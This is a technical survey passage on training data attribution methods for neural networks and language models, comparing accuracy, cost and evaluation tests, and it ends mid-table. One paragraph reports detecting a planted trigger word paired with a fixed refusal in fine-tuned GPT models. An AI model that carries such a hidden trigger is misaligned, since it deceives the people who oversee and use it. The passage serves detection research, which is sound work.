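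The savings in training time also depend on training taking much longer than computing gradients. The MNIST network trained for 100 epochs, so a single gradient pass over the data took little compute by comparison. If a language model sees each training text only once, computing gradients for the whole corpus takes about as much compute as pretraining did. Each independent model then requires two such passes, one for training and one for gradients, while each dropout mask requires only the gradient pass, so dropout could save at most half the compute.

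### LoRA ensembles

For transformers, Deng and colleagues also tried fine-tuning one base model several times with LoRA adapters, which are small sets of added weights. They trained the piano model on all the data for 10 epochs instead of the usual 20. They then trained several LoRA adapters on this base for another 10 epochs, each on a different random half of the data, and averaged the TRAK scores over the adapted models.

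One base model with three adapters reached about the same LDS as five independently trained models. It needed 78.4% less training time, 60.5% less time to compute the scores, and 79.6% fewer parameters. Unlike dropout masks, the adapters also reduce the number of gradient passes, from five to three.

The base model has already learned from every example, including those outside the half of the data that an adapter trains on. Retraining only the last layer, a similar shortcut, ruined Feldman and Zhang's estimates. The shortcut should do less harm here, because TRAK computes scores from gradients instead of comparing models with and without an example. But it makes the adapted models more alike than models trained from scratch on different halves.

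These experiments were all small, with 5,000 training examples in every setting and models of between 110,000 and 13 million parameters. The LoRA result comes from a single model and dataset.

### DAUNCE: attribution from the covariance of losses

In *DAUNCE*, Pan, Ye and colleagues (2025) perturb one trained model many times and record how the losses on individual examples change, instead of computing influence scores for each model and averaging them. A training example gets a high score for a query if their losses tend to rise and fall together across the perturbed models.

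Let θ₀ be the trained parameters, Lᵢ the loss on training example i, and gᵢ its gradient at θ₀. For each perturbed model, they draw a random number ξᵢ between 0 and 1 for every example and continue training from θ₀ on

(1/n) Σᵢ [ Lᵢ(θ) − 2ξᵢ gᵢᵀ(θ − θ₀) ].

If every ξᵢ were one half, the second term would exactly cancel the slope of the loss at θ₀ and the model would stay where it is. Random values leave a small random slope, and the model moves by approximately

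θₖ − θ₀ ≈ H⁻¹ · (1/n) Σᵢ (2ξᵢ − 1) gᵢ,

where H is the Hessian. After training K such models, the score of example i for query q is the covariance of their losses:

(1/(K − 1)) Σₖ (Lᵢ(θₖ) − L̄ᵢ)(L_q(θₖ) − L̄_q).

The bars mark averages over the K models. Since each loss changes by roughly its gradient times the displacement, this covariance is approximately gᵢᵀCg_q, where C is the covariance matrix of the displacements. If the average of gᵢgᵢᵀ equals H, then C is proportional to H⁻¹ and the score is proportional to the influence function. Training in effect supplies the inverse curvature through the displacements, so the method doesn't need to compute or invert a curvature matrix.

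The average of gᵢgᵢᵀ is the empirical Fisher, which generally differs from the Hessian in a trained network, so the match with the influence function is approximate. Pan and colleagues also stop training before reaching the minimum, which probably acts like damping because a short run barely moves the parameters in flat directions.

DAUNCE is closely related to random projection. If C is proportional to H⁻¹, the K loss changes of an example are the half-whitened gradient H^(−1/2)g projected onto K random directions. Because the inverse comes before the projection, DAUNCE avoids the extra damping that TRAK's projection causes. But K is much smaller than the usual projection dimensions, and the typical error in a correlation between two examples' losses is about 1/√K, or 0.1 for 100 models and 0.07 for 200. With 100 models, the largest spurious correlation among 20,000 unrelated training examples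 would be around 0.4, so the very top of a ranking may contain a lot of noise unless the real effects are strong.

In return, the method stores only K losses per training example, or 400 bytes in half precision for 200 models. It also has to keep all the perturbed models, because a new query needs one forward pass through each.

### DAUNCE's results

For a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, Pan and colleagues trained 200 perturbed models for one epoch each, on random subsets containing 30% of the data. If an epoch means one pass through the subset, this equals 60 passes through the full training set. The LDS was 0.124 using the covariance and 0.130 using the correlation, which divides out the size of each example's loss changes and so gives less weight to outliers. An exponential curve fitted to the results levels off at 0.16, so adding many more models would probably improve the LDS only modestly.

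DAUNCE had a higher LDS than TRAK and LoGra and about the same LDS as EK-FAC, but Pan and colleagues ran all the other methods on a single model. A fair test would give TRAK, which relies on its ensemble, as many models as the same amount of computation allows. The LDS of 0.271 that Park and colleagues reported for TRAK with 20 models isn't directly comparable, because it was measured against a different set of retrained models.

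The method also works on larger language models. Pan and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 mathematics problems and Llama-3.1-8B on 20,000 instruction-following examples. For each model, they trained 100 LoRA perturbations, each for 30 steps of 64 examples, which together equals about ten passes through the dataset. They then removed the training examples with the highest total scores over all the test questions and fine-tuned again with three seeds.

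On mathematics, removing 500 to 3,000 examples chosen by DAUNCE hurt performance more than removing the same number chosen by LoGra. On instruction following, LoGra was slightly better at 5,000 removals and DAUNCE was much better at larger ones. Those larger removals went up to 17,500 of the 20,000 examples, so this is a very coarse test. Summing scores over hundreds of test questions also averages out much of the noise, so these results are weak evidence of how well DAUNCE ranks examples for a single query.

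DAUNCE can also run without gradients. Pan and colleagues drop the random linear term and fine-tune on random subsets, which requires only a fine-tuning service and access to the losses. This change lowered the LDS slightly on CIFAR-10. They also tested this version on three of OpenAI's smaller GPT models, after fine-tuning each on 5,000 questions, 500 of which contained a trigger word and were paired with a fixed refusal. With 50 perturbed models, the top examples for triggered queries consistently included some with the trigger. This is encouraging for models whose weights are secret, but a tenth of the training data contained the trigger, and they showed results for randomly sampled queries instead of reporting a success rate.

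### Does an average explain the model in use?

Averaging attribution scores over seeds improves LDS partly because LDS, as Mlodozeniec and colleagues point out, measures how well a method ranks changes in the mean output over training runs. Attribution scores that perfectly described how one particular model came to behave as it does could still have a low LDS.

Suppose a model can learn a fact from either of two documents, and that it learns the fact from document A with half of all random seeds and from document B with the other half. An ensemble would give each document about half the credit. This describes the training procedure well, but not any single model, since each one learned the fact from only one of the documents.

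The case for averaging is that people usually want to act on the scores. Karthikeyan K and Søgaard argue that if someone removes harmful examples and retrains, the retrained model will come from new random choices, so the scores should hold for models in general. Park and colleagues add that the training data cannot explain differences between models trained with different seeds, since the data was the same.

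But someone investigating a deployed model often wants to know about that particular model. *Responsibility* (2022) holds that explanations should differ between seeds because the models do. When a small digit classifier was trained with three seeds, some of the most responsible training images were the same each time and others were not. The paper takes this as confirmation that its method captures real differences between the models, but a method with a lot of random error would produce the same pattern.

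The question about a single model has a definite answer for a fixed initialisation and data order. Unrolled differentiation computes it by tracking how slightly lowering one example's weight would change the parameters at every step of training. Mlodozeniec and colleagues prove that under certain conditions, including a suitably decreasing learning rate and convergence to a local minimum, the result approaches the influence function plus a component in directions where the loss is completely flat. On a small regression task, the correlation between the two methods' predictions rose to about 90% late in training. This supports interpreting a single model's influence scores as a description of that model, at least when it has trained for long enough.

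An ensemble may have a better use than averaging. Mlodozeniec and colleagues treat each trained model as one sample from the distribution of models that the dataset can produce. Shifting each model's output by a training example's influence score for that model approximates a sample from the output distribution of models trained without that example. One can then compare the distributions with and without the example in any way.

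The mean output over training runs can miss important effects of a training example. Suppose the output is 0 in every run when an example is present, and either +1 or −1 with equal probability when it is absent. The example has no effect on the mean, but including it removes all the variation between runs. Mlodozeniec and colleagues found a milder case in a one-dimensional regression, where removing one point sharply increased the spread of the predictions but moved their mean only modestly. On MNIST, they used influence functions to pick training images whose removal was predicted to reduce the variance between runs without changing the mean much, and retraining confirmed the prediction.

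If removing a training example changes each model's output f by d, the variance between runs changes by 2 cov(f, d) + var(d). The ensemble members' individual outputs and scores are enough to compute both terms, but their average score alone is not.

Projection noise, by contrast, is an error whichever question one asks. Someone who cares about a single deployed model can average over several projections of that model's gradients without using models trained from other seeds. In Deng and colleagues' MNIST test, this alone raised the LDS of one model from 0.122 to 0.217.

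## Comparison with methods that use full gradients and explicit curvature

Averaging over many projections brings TRAK's scores closer to those it would give without projection, but even the unprojected scores may predict the results of retraining poorly. Comparing TRAK with methods that keep the full gradients helps separate this problem from projection error, provided every method uses the same number of trained models. The 2023 comparison in which TRAK performed best used more models for TRAK than for influence functions, and applied influence functions only to the last layer.

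### One model each, then ten

Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024) ran a fairer test in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*. They compared TRAK, TracIn and EK-FAC influence functions with their own method, SOURCE, which also uses checkpoints from earlier in training. In one experiment, they trained a three-layer network on about 6,000 clothing images from FashionMNIST and computed the LDS using 100 subsets, each half the size of the training set.

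| Method | LDS, one model | LDS, ten models |
|---|---|---|
| TRAK | 0.08 | 0.26 |
| TracIn | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| EK-FAC influence functions | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| SOURCE | 0.46 | 0.53 |

A single model with EK-FAC did better than ten models with TRAK. The difference in means that Feldman and Zhang used reached only 0.11, even with 512 models.

TRAK gained the most from averaging ten models. Its LDS rose by a factor of 3.25, about the square root of ten, so the models' errors seem to be almost independent. If this growth continued, TRAK would need about 13 models to match one EK-FAC model and about 30 to match an average of ten. The averaging formula from the discussion of ensembles suggests that EK-FAC's LDS would level off near 0.48 and SOURCE's near 0.54.

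TRAK could probably have done better in this test. It used a projection dimension of 4,096 for about 6,000 training examples and no damping, which Wang and colleagues found works badly. But EK-FAC also had almost no damping (10⁻⁸), so tuning might have raised its LDS too. The ten TRAK models were trained on random halves of the data, as TRAK's design requires, while the other methods used models trained on all of it. This probably helped TRAK, since the LDS subsets were also halves of the data.

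The other tasks included regression, text classification and larger image classifiers. With one model, SOURCE performed best on every task. With ten models, the only exception was CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-9, where SOURCE was still best at finding images whose removal causes a misclassification. TRAK has no result for language modelling because no public implementation existed for that task.

TRAK's low scores don't show that projection itself is the problem. On GPT-2, the largest projection Li and colleagues tested, with explicit damping, came within 0.006 of EK-FAC's LDS. TRAK's matrix has an advantage over EK-FAC because it includes correlations between layers. On FashionMNIST, that advantage was evidently too small to make up for the noise and poor damping.

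### What better curvature is worth

In *Better Hessians Matter*, Hong and Mlodozeniec (2025) found, in a controlled classification setting, that better Hessian approximations consistently gave better attribution scores. This was not guaranteed, because the influence function itself only approximates retraining. They also examined separately the steps that lead from the Hessian to K-FAC, and found that most of the error came from K-FAC's eigenvalues, which EK-FAC corrects.

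K-FAC can get the eigenvalues wrong because it treats a layer's inputs and output gradients as independent. Suppose a layer has two inputs and two outputs. Half the time, only the first input and the first output's gradient are nonzero, and the other half, only the second input and the second output's gradient are. The nonzero values all have size 1. K-FAC assigns a curvature of 1/4 to all four weights, but the true curvature is 1/2 for the two weights that connect matching inputs and outputs, and zero for the other two. With λ = 0.01, K-FAC multiplies the gradients of the zero-curvature weights by 3.8 when it should multiply them by 100. EK-FAC gets the right values by measuring the gradients' mean squares along these axes.

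Errors in low-curvature directions matter only if those directions help predict the results of retraining. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) examines the step that multiplies a gradient by the inverse curvature matrix. Keeping only the high-curvature directions lowered LDS on MNIST and FashionMNIST, so the discarded directions had helped. This is a problem for projection, which adds damping of its own, and for compression methods that keep only the highest-curvature directions.

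But Hu and colleagues found that too little damping also lowers LDS. The two findings are compatible if flat directions contain both useful information and a lot of noise that differs between training runs. An ensemble averages out some of that noise, so it may work best with less damping than a single model needs. Park and colleagues' results with larger ensembles also suggest this.

Researchers also disagree about which matrix to approximate. Grosse and colleagues prefer to compute it with labels sampled from the model's predictions. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) uses the actual training labels, on the grounds that the influence function is derived from the minimum of the training loss. This argument is sound for the Hessian, but the empirical Fisher, which is computed with the training labels, can still differ from the Hessian.

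### SOURCE: how long the model trained

Even an exact Hessian describes the curvature only at the end of training. If training stops early, the model has moved little in flat directions, so removing an example cannot shift the parameters in those directions as much as the inverse Hessian predicts.

Unrolled differentiation avoids this problem by tracing how removing a training example changes the parameters over the course of training. Each time the example would have contributed a gradient, its absence shifts the parameters slightly. Every later step of gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies that shift by I − ηH, which shrinks it quickly in directions of high curvature and slowly in directions of low curvature. The exact calculation needs the parameters at every step. The largest model for which Bae, Lin and colleagues knew of a full calculation had 300,000 parameters.

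SOURCE divides training into a few segments and treats the average gradient and curvature as constant within each. For a segment of K steps, the inverse curvature 1/σ in a direction with curvature σ becomes

(1 − e^(−ηKσ)) / σ.

In steep directions this is almost 1/σ, as in the influence function. In flat directions it approaches ηK, the furthest a unit gradient could have moved the parameters during the segment.

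The model from the first section has curvature 10 in one direction and 0.1 in the other. With ηK = 10, SOURCE multiplies the gradient by 0.1 in the steep direction and 6.3 in the flat one. The undamped inverse gives 0.1 and 10. Damping with λ = 1/(ηK) = 0.1 gives 0.099 and 5, close to SOURCE's values. Damping can therefore approximate the effect of finite training, and longer runs need less damping.

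Later segments also shrink the effects of earlier ones. A following segment of the same length multiplies them by e^(−ηKσ), which in the example leaves almost nothing in the steep direction and 37% in the flat one. Information from early in training therefore remains mainly in flat directions.

Bae, Lin and colleagues ran SOURCE with three segments and six checkpoints and approximated the curvature with EK-FAC. This takes about six times as much computation as EK-FAC influence functions and requires the checkpoints and learning rates. First averaging the parameters within each segment halves the computation, and on FashionMNIST it lowered the single-model LDS only from 0.46 to 0.42. SOURCE with one model was about as accurate as EK-FAC influence functions with ten, so where training is slow, saving checkpoints takes much less computation than training an ensemble.

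Part of SOURCE's lead may come from damping. The learning rate, momentum and number of steps in the FashionMNIST test imply a λ of about 0.005 for each segment, roughly 500,000 times the value used for EK-FAC. An EK-FAC baseline with λ = 0.005 would show how much the earlier checkpoints add. But unrolling without curvature does not work well. Hydra, which sets the Hessian to zero in the unrolled formula, had an LDS of 0.16 with one model.

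The difference is clearer when training stops early. When Bae, Lin and colleagues gave 30% of the clothing images random labels and trained for only three epochs, EK-FAC influence functions did worse than TracIn, and SOURCE did best. Influence functions had the same problem in linear models, so it does not depend on the complicated loss surface of a neural network. SOURCE's lead in the linear models shrank as training continued, and at the exact optimum, influence functions accurately predicted the effect of removing even one example.

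SOURCE can also separate stages of training. In one experiment, a network trained first on digits rotated by 0, 15, 45 and 60 degrees, then on digits rotated by 30 degrees. The queries were digits at 30 degrees, and the task was to attribute the final model's outputs to the first stage. TRAK and influence functions cannot represent the order of the stages, so they treated both datasets as one. SOURCE performed strongly in comparison. Separating stages matters for language models, which are usually pretrained and then fine-tuned, although the largest model in these experiments had only about 120 million parameters.

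### MAGIC: the exact derivative of one training run

*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) calculates the unrolled derivative exactly for much larger models. It gives every training example a weight of 1 and differentiates the query output with respect to all the weights. The calculation starts with the query gradient at the final parameters and works backward through training one step at a time. At each step, it records how the weights of the examples in that batch affected the output, then computes the gradient with respect to the parameters before that step. Each example's score is the sum of its recorded effects.

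For instance, suppose a model has one parameter θ, which starts at 0 and is trained with a learning rate of 0.5. Step 1 uses example A, with loss (θ − 1)²/2, and step 2 uses example B, with loss (θ − 3)²/2. The parameter moves to 0.5 and then to 1.75. If the query output is θ itself, B's score is 1.25. A's score is 0.25, because step 2 halves the shift that A caused. Removing either example alone lowers the output by exactly its score. Removing both lowers it by 1.75, but the scores add up to only 1.5. This error of 0.25 comes from adding up individual effects, so a more accurate derivative would not remove it.

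Saving the model after every training step would take too much space, so MAGIC uses an algorithm called REPLAY, which keeps a few saved states and recomputes the others. The number of states in memory grows logarithmically with the number of steps. In practice, each query takes three to five times as much computation as training the model.

The training run has to be smooth, meaning that a small change in the data weights changes the derivative only slightly. Many standard training procedures are not smooth. Ilyas and Engstrom adjusted the optimiser for their language models to stop the derivatives from growing too large. Another workaround is to start the calculation after the first few hundred training steps, but this leaves out the effect of the data in those steps.

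### Why an LDS of 0.96 is not comparable with TRAK's usual scores

Ilyas and Engstrom removed a random 1% of the training data and retrained with the same initialisation and data order. For a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, MAGIC's LDS was 0.96, compared with about 0.25 for existing methods. For a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model instruction-tuned with LoRA, MAGIC's LDS was 0.97, while TRAK and EK-FAC did no better than chance. MAGIC also predicted the size of the changes in loss, while the other methods' predictions had the wrong order of magnitude.

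MAGIC fixes the seed and predicts how that particular run would have gone with different data, whereas TRAK's ensemble estimates the average effect over many runs. If half the variance in the fixed run's outputs came from data effects that cancel out across seeds, even a perfect prediction of the average effect would have a correlation of only 0.71 with those outputs. TRAK's scores in this test are therefore low partly because it estimates a different quantity from the one the test measures. Averaging MAGIC's scores over several seeds would estimate the average effect, but would require a separate calculation for each query and seed.

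Removing only 1% of the data also favors methods based on derivatives, because a linear approximation is usually more accurate for small changes. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) later reported a test over ten seeds in which MAGIC's LDS on CIFAR-10 was 0.91 with 1% of the data removed and 0.78 with 5% removed. For a small language model fine-tuned on 2,048 passages from children's stories, the LDS was above 0.99 at both removal rates. The linear approximation can evidently stay accurate for larger removals in fine-tuning than in training from scratch, though the experiments also differed in data and architecture.

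MAGIC suits a small number of queries. Each CIFAR-10 query takes about 15 minutes on an A100 GPU, so 2,000 queries would take 500 GPU-hours, while TRAK with 20 models took 20 minutes in Park and colleagues' comparison. For a single query, Ilyas and Engstrom found MAGIC faster than TRAK or EK-FAC. Most of the computation in those two methods does not depend on the number of queries. *GUILD* (2026) applies MAGIC to imitation learning, where a policy learns from demonstrations. Its only query is a single performance measure, so one calculation scores every demonstration.

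Chen and colleagues tried to reduce the cost for many queries by differentiating weighted combinations of them. They approximate each query's scores using the results for the combinations, so this is again a form of compression, applied to queries instead of gradients. They proposed two ways to choose the combinations, MAGE and SPELL. On CIFAR-10, with 500 queries and 1% of the data removed, the results were:

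| Method | Backward calculations | Relative error in the scores | LDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAGE | 100 | 0.16 | 0.34 |
| SPELL | 100 | 0.78 | 0.45 |
| MAGIC | 500 | 0 | 0.91 |

MAGE reproduces the full table of scores far more accurately than SPELL but predicts retraining less well, even though the uncompressed scores are very accurate. The relative error depends mostly on queries with large scores, while LDS counts every query equally. With a fifth of MAGIC's backward passes, both methods lose at least half of its LDS, and they need an additional forward pass for each backward pass.

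### Does influence fade during training?

*Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do* (2023) examined five assumptions behind influence functions, concerning convexity, numerical stability, the training trajectory and parameter divergence. It concluded that most of the problems can be fixed but that parameter divergence cannot. The parameters of two runs with slightly different data diverge, so influence functions lose predictive power as training continues, even if training is deterministic.

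Suppose removing a training example displaces the parameters by 0.001 in some direction, and the displacement doubles every 100 steps. After 1,000 steps, it is about 1. By then, the two models may be in regions where the loss has different slopes, and a derivative along the original run no longer describes the difference between them.

MAGIC's results partly address this concern by showing that a derivative can predict deterministic retraining almost perfectly. But they hold for small removals and sufficiently smooth training, which may be the conditions under which divergence stays limited. They do not show that influence remains predictable in an ordinary long pretraining run. The 2023 analysis also found that a few fine-tuning steps on influential examples could correct a model's mistakes, a use of influence functions that does not require accurate predictions of retraining.

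### Diffusion models

Diffusion models generate images by removing noise step by step. During training, the model is given an image with random noise added and predicts the noise. The loss is the squared error of that prediction, so the obvious way to apply TRAK is to use the gradient of this loss.

Zheng, Pang and colleagues tried replacing the loss with other functions in D-TRAK, a variant of TRAK introduced in 2023. According to *Diffusion Attribution Score* (2024), such a replacement improved attribution, even though TRAK's derivation does not justify it. Approximating the original formula more faithfully would not have produced this improvement.

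One possible explanation is that the gradient of a squared error contains the error itself as a factor. Part of that error comes from the random noise drawn for the image, which is unrelated to the training data. The gradient of a function of the prediction alone would not contain this factor. The loss can also stay the same when the output changes, for example if the correct value is 0 and retraining changes the prediction from 0.1 to −0.1.

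Some parts of a diffusion model are also much more useful for attribution than others. *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution* divided the fine-tuned weights of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, into 128 groups and computed D-TRAK scores from each group separately. Scores from two of the blocks that increase the image's resolution had a much higher average LDS than the rest. In a separate test with 600 synthetic images, different layers worked best for finding training images that matched the generated image's subject, style or background.

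The method therefore learns a weight for each group and multiplies the query gradient by it. It has no correct attributions to learn from, so it treats the top-ranked training examples under the current weights as correct. It then adjusts the weights to raise the average score of those examples relative to the size of all the scores, and updates the ranking at each step. The paper reports better attribution for images and text.

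Favouring some layers over others can reduce noise from uninformative layers, but it may also reinforce mistakes. If the wrong examples rank highest because their gradients have large norms, the method will favour the layers that keep them there. It is therefore especially important to check the results against retrained models.

### What each remedy can fix

The experiments above involve six sources of error, and most remedies affect only one or two of them.

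| Source of error | What reduces it | What does not help |
|---|---|---|
| Projection | More dimensions; repeated projections for the random part | More checkpoints with the same projection |
| Wrong damping | Tuning λ; SOURCE's estimate from the length of training | More models with the same λ |
| Block-wise curvature | EK-FAC's eigenvalues within layers; a full matrix across layers | More dimensions within each layer |
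| Unfinished training | SOURCE or MAGIC | A better Hessian at the last checkpoint |
| Linearisation | Retraining on subsets of the relevant size | More dimensions or better curvature |
| Seed noise | More models, or fixing the seed if one run is the target | More dimensions for a single model |

Increasing the projection dimension can at best reproduce the unprojected score. If that score is wrong because it is calculated by adding up the effects of individual training examples, a larger projection won't correct the error.

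Averaging over models is similarly limited because it cannot remove a bias that all the models share. Damping, block-wise curvature and unfinished training can all cause such biases.

Linearisation applies both to the effect of a parameter change on the output and to the sum over removed examples. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) addresses the first by considering a distribution of parameters around the trained model. The leading term of its score is the damped influence function, and further terms capture curvature in the query output. But the method still gives each example a single score, so adding the scores misses interactions such as the one between A and B.

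The final table compares the main methods by computation per query and accuracy. Unmarked LDS values come from the FashionMNIST test with half-size subsets. An asterisk marks values from CIFAR-10 with a fixed training run and 1% of the data removed, which are not comparable with the unmarked ones. The per-query figures exclude training and any preparation shared by all queries.

| Method | Models needed | Cost per query | LDS | Main failure |
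|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRAK | 10 or more for good results | One gradient per model and a search of the gradient store | 0.08 with 1 model, 0.26 with 10 | Noisy scores from a single model |
| EK-FAC influence functions | 1, better with 10 | One pass over the training gradients per model, which several queries can share | 0.30 with 1 model, 0.45 with 10 | Unfinished or multi-stage training |
| SOURCE | 1, with 6 checkpoints | Six passes over the training gradients, which several queries can share | 0.46 with 1 model, 0.53 with 10 | Gradients or curvature that change quickly within a segment |
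| MAGIC | 1* | 3 to 5 times the cost of training | 0.91* | Cost with many queries; large removals |
| SPELL, 100 calculations for 500 queries | 1* | One fifth of a backward and a forward calculation | 0.45* | Query effects that the measured combinations miss |

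## Evidence from models too large to retrain

Developers usually pretrain a language model with billions of parameters only once, so nobody can observe what it would have done without a given document. Researchers instead check whether the texts an attribution method retrieves state the fact in the model's answer, whether a little more training on those texts makes the answer more likely, or whether fine-tuning on examples the method selects gives a better model. A method can do well on any of these checks and still predict the results of retraining badly.

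### Texts that support an answer and texts that cause it

Park and colleagues tested fact tracing, the task of finding the training texts that state a given fact, on a model that they could still retrain. They fine-tuned mT5-small, a language model with 300 million parameters, on short encyclopaedia abstracts. Their queries were facts that the model got right only after this fine-tuning, and the benchmark labels the abstracts that state each fact.

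The usual measure is the mean reciprocal rank (MRR), which averages, across queries, one divided by the rank of the first text that states the fact. If that text comes first for one query and fourth for another, the MRR is (1 + 1/4)/2 = 0.625. Park and colleagues compared TRAK and TracIn with BM25, a keyword search that ranks texts by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight. They then removed the top-ranked abstracts, fine-tuned again, and measured how much accuracy fell on 50 of the queries, averaging over eight models.

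| Abstracts chosen by | MRR | Fall in accuracy after removal |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.77 | 10% |
| TRAK | 0.42 | 34% |
| TracIn | 0.09 | – |
| The benchmark's own labels | – | 12% |

BM25 is much better than TRAK at finding abstracts that state the fact, but removing the abstracts TRAK chooses lowers accuracy over three times as much as removing those BM25 chooses. Even removing all the abstracts labelled as stating the facts lowers accuracy by only 12%.

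Park and colleagues suggest several ways a model could still answer. It could combine two abstracts, one placing the largest pyramid in Giza and another placing Giza in Egypt, neither of which answers the question alone. It could also learn a pattern, such as how English forms the names of nationalities, from abstracts about other countries. Some labels may also be wrong, though probably not enough to explain the whole gap.

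MRR measures how well a method finds texts that support an answer. Readers can use these texts to check the answer, but a search engine can find them without any access to the model. A text that caused the answer may not mention the fact at all, so a low MRR doesn't show that a method's attributions are wrong.

### TrackStar: searching a whole pretraining corpus

Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, searched the entire pretraining corpus of a model with 8 billion parameters. They trained the model on C4, a collection of web text with 365 million passages and 160 billion tokens. Their method, TrackStar, turns each passage's gradient into a short vector in four steps:

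1. Divide each entry by the square root of its average squared value, which the optimiser already tracks during training.
2. Reduce the result to 65,536 dimensions with a factored random projection.
3. Multiply by R^(−1/2), where R is a curvature matrix computed from the projected gradients.
4. Rescale the vector to unit length.

TrackStar scores a passage by taking the dot product of its vector and the query's vector. Like TRAK, it uses a projected curvature matrix, but it also corrects the gradients of individual weights before the projection mixes them, because a few weights with very large gradients could otherwise dominate every score.

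TrackStar's R is also a weighted average of two matrices, one from training passages and one from the queries. All the queries about countries, for example, share the phrase "is located in the following country", and without the query matrix the top results tended to resemble that template. On C4, the query matrix gets 99% of the weight. R then suppresses what the queries have in common instead of estimating the training loss's curvature, so the scores no longer approximate the ordinary influence function.

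The gradient store takes up 87 TB, or about a quarter of a megabyte per passage. When Chang and colleagues reached this limit, at 65,536 dimensions, retrieval was still improving with projection dimension for the 8-billion-parameter model, though it had begun to level off for the models with 154 million and 1 billion parameters. They suspect that facts about a huge number of separate people and places are especially hard to compress.

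### Tail-patch tests

Chang and colleagues measure influence without retraining by using what they call a tail-patch test. They train the final model for one more step on a single retrieved passage, with the pretraining settings unchanged, and record how much the probability of the correct answer rises. They then average this increase over the top ten passages for each query.

The study used 5,415 factual queries to search two collections. The first contains 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences with labels for the facts they state. The model was pretrained on C4, so searching the first collection tests retrieval and the effect of a training step but doesn't trace the model's actual training data. The second collection is C4 itself, where another language model judged whether a passage states the fact.

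| Method | MRR, Wikipedia | Tail-patch, Wikipedia | MRR, C4 | Tail-patch, C4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.592 | +0.41% | 0.687 | +0.83% |
| Gecko (text embeddings) | 0.620 | +0.31% | 0.636 | +0.54% |
| TRAK | 0.001 | −0.02% | – | – |
| Gradient dot product | – | – | 0.003 | +0.04% |
| Gradient cosine | 0.300 | +0.71% | 0.252 | +1.95% |
| TrackStar | 0.365 | +0.90% | 0.338 | +2.11% |
| Sentences labelled as stating the fact | – | +0.52% | – | – |

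The dot product and cosine rows include the optimiser correction but not R. As with mT5-small, text search finds supporting passages more often than the gradient methods do, but the passages the gradient methods find affect the model more. A training step on a sentence retrieved by TrackStar raises the answer's probability more than a step on a sentence that states the fact.

The number of candidates strongly affected TRAK's accuracy. With only 300 distractors per query, Chang and colleagues' version of TRAK had an MRR of 0.401, close to Park and colleagues' result. With all 19.6 million sentences, the MRR fell to 0.001. They mostly blame TRAK's output function, which they applied to whole sequences rather than single tokens, and its lack of normalisation. Projection alone is an unlikely cause, since the other gradient methods also used it and did far better.

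On C4, rescaling the vectors to unit length accounts for nearly all of the improvement over the plain dot product. This fits the earlier analysis of projection noise, which grows with the length of the training gradient. TrackStar sums gradients over tokens, so long passages have long gradients, and without normalisation they often ranked at the top despite being irrelevant. A training step on them raised the answer's probability by only 0.04%, much less than one would expect if their exact dot products with the query had been large.

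### What one more training step can establish

A tail-patch test directly observes the effect of adding a passage at the end of training. To see how this differs from the effect of removing it, let g be the passage's gradient, g' the gradient of the query loss, η the learning rate, and D a diagonal matrix with the optimiser's scaling of each weight. Ignoring momentum, the step moves the parameters by −ηDg, so for a small step the query loss falls by approximately

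η g'ᵀ D g.

This is a rescaled gradient dot product, so gradient methods start with an advantage over BM25. The formula also has no inverse curvature term, because the other training examples do not limit how far the parameters move in a single step on one passage.

That may explain why the curvature matrix, R, matters so little here. On C4, leaving out R lowers the tail-patch score only from 2.11% to 1.95%, whereas TRAK's LDS fell sharply without the inverse of its curvature matrix. Tail-patch tests are therefore poor evidence about the curvature step, which causes much of the error in projected influence functions.

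The test can also miss the causes of well-learned facts. Suppose a model has read a thousand passages about Munich being in Germany and gives the right answer a probability of 0.99. Training on one more passage can add at most 0.01, even if the model would get the answer wrong without those thousand passages. Chang and colleagues mention this saturation as a possible reason TrackStar found fewer passages that state the fact when the fact was among the most common.

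Conversely, a passage can raise the probability of an answer without teaching the fact. For the query about the language of the word "Présent", the model wrongly answered "English", and one of the top passages was a website notice repeating that an entry was "only available in English and All Languages". Training on this notice might well make "English" more likely after many other prompts too. A tail-patch test would measure the increase for this query but not for the other prompts.

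Many of TrackStar's other results suggest that the model's answers were guesses based on partial information. For a question about where Alemayehu Shumye died, the top passage was about a different Alemayehu. For one about a Dutch writer's native language, the top passage said he was born in Amsterdam. But for the city where Cadillac was founded, the top passage was a podcast listing with no apparent connection to cars. For facts that C4 mentions between 100 and 1,000 times, close to 40% of the top ten passages stated the fact, and about another 40% didn't state it but matched at least part of a name.

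Larger models and longer training raised TrackStar's MRR. Chang and colleagues take this as a sign that better models rely more on texts that state the facts. The increase could also mean that the gradients of better models are easier to search, and MRR alone is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

### LESS: choosing data for fine-tuning

Data selection is a more practical test of attribution scores. In *LESS*, Xia, Malladi and colleagues (2024) used projected gradients to choose fine-tuning examples for a particular task, given only a few examples of that task. If training on the chosen examples produces a better model than training on random ones, the scores must contain useful information.

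LESS first fine-tunes a model on a random 5% of the candidate data for four epochs, training only LoRA adapters and saving a checkpoint after each epoch. At every checkpoint, it computes the update the Adam optimiser would make for each candidate, projects it to 8,192 dimensions, and takes its cosine similarity with the projected average gradient of the task examples. Each candidate's score is the sum of its four cosine similarities, weighted by the learning rate. LESS uses no inverse curvature matrix, so it is closer to TracIn than to TRAK.

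Cosine similarity again corrects for length, but in the opposite direction. LESS averages the gradient over tokens instead of summing it, and because the tokens' gradients partly cancel, the average for a long completion tends to have a small norm. Without normalisation, LESS favours short examples, and the fine-tuned models are markedly worse.

Xia and colleagues selected 5% of about 270,000 instruction examples and tested the resulting models on MMLU (multiple-choice questions), TyDiQA (questions in nine languages) and BBH (reasoning problems). For Llama-2-7B, the scores were:

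| Training data | MMLU | TyDiQA | BBH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random 5% | 46.5 | 52.7 | 38.9 |
| BM25, 5% | 47.6 | 52.7 | 39.8 |
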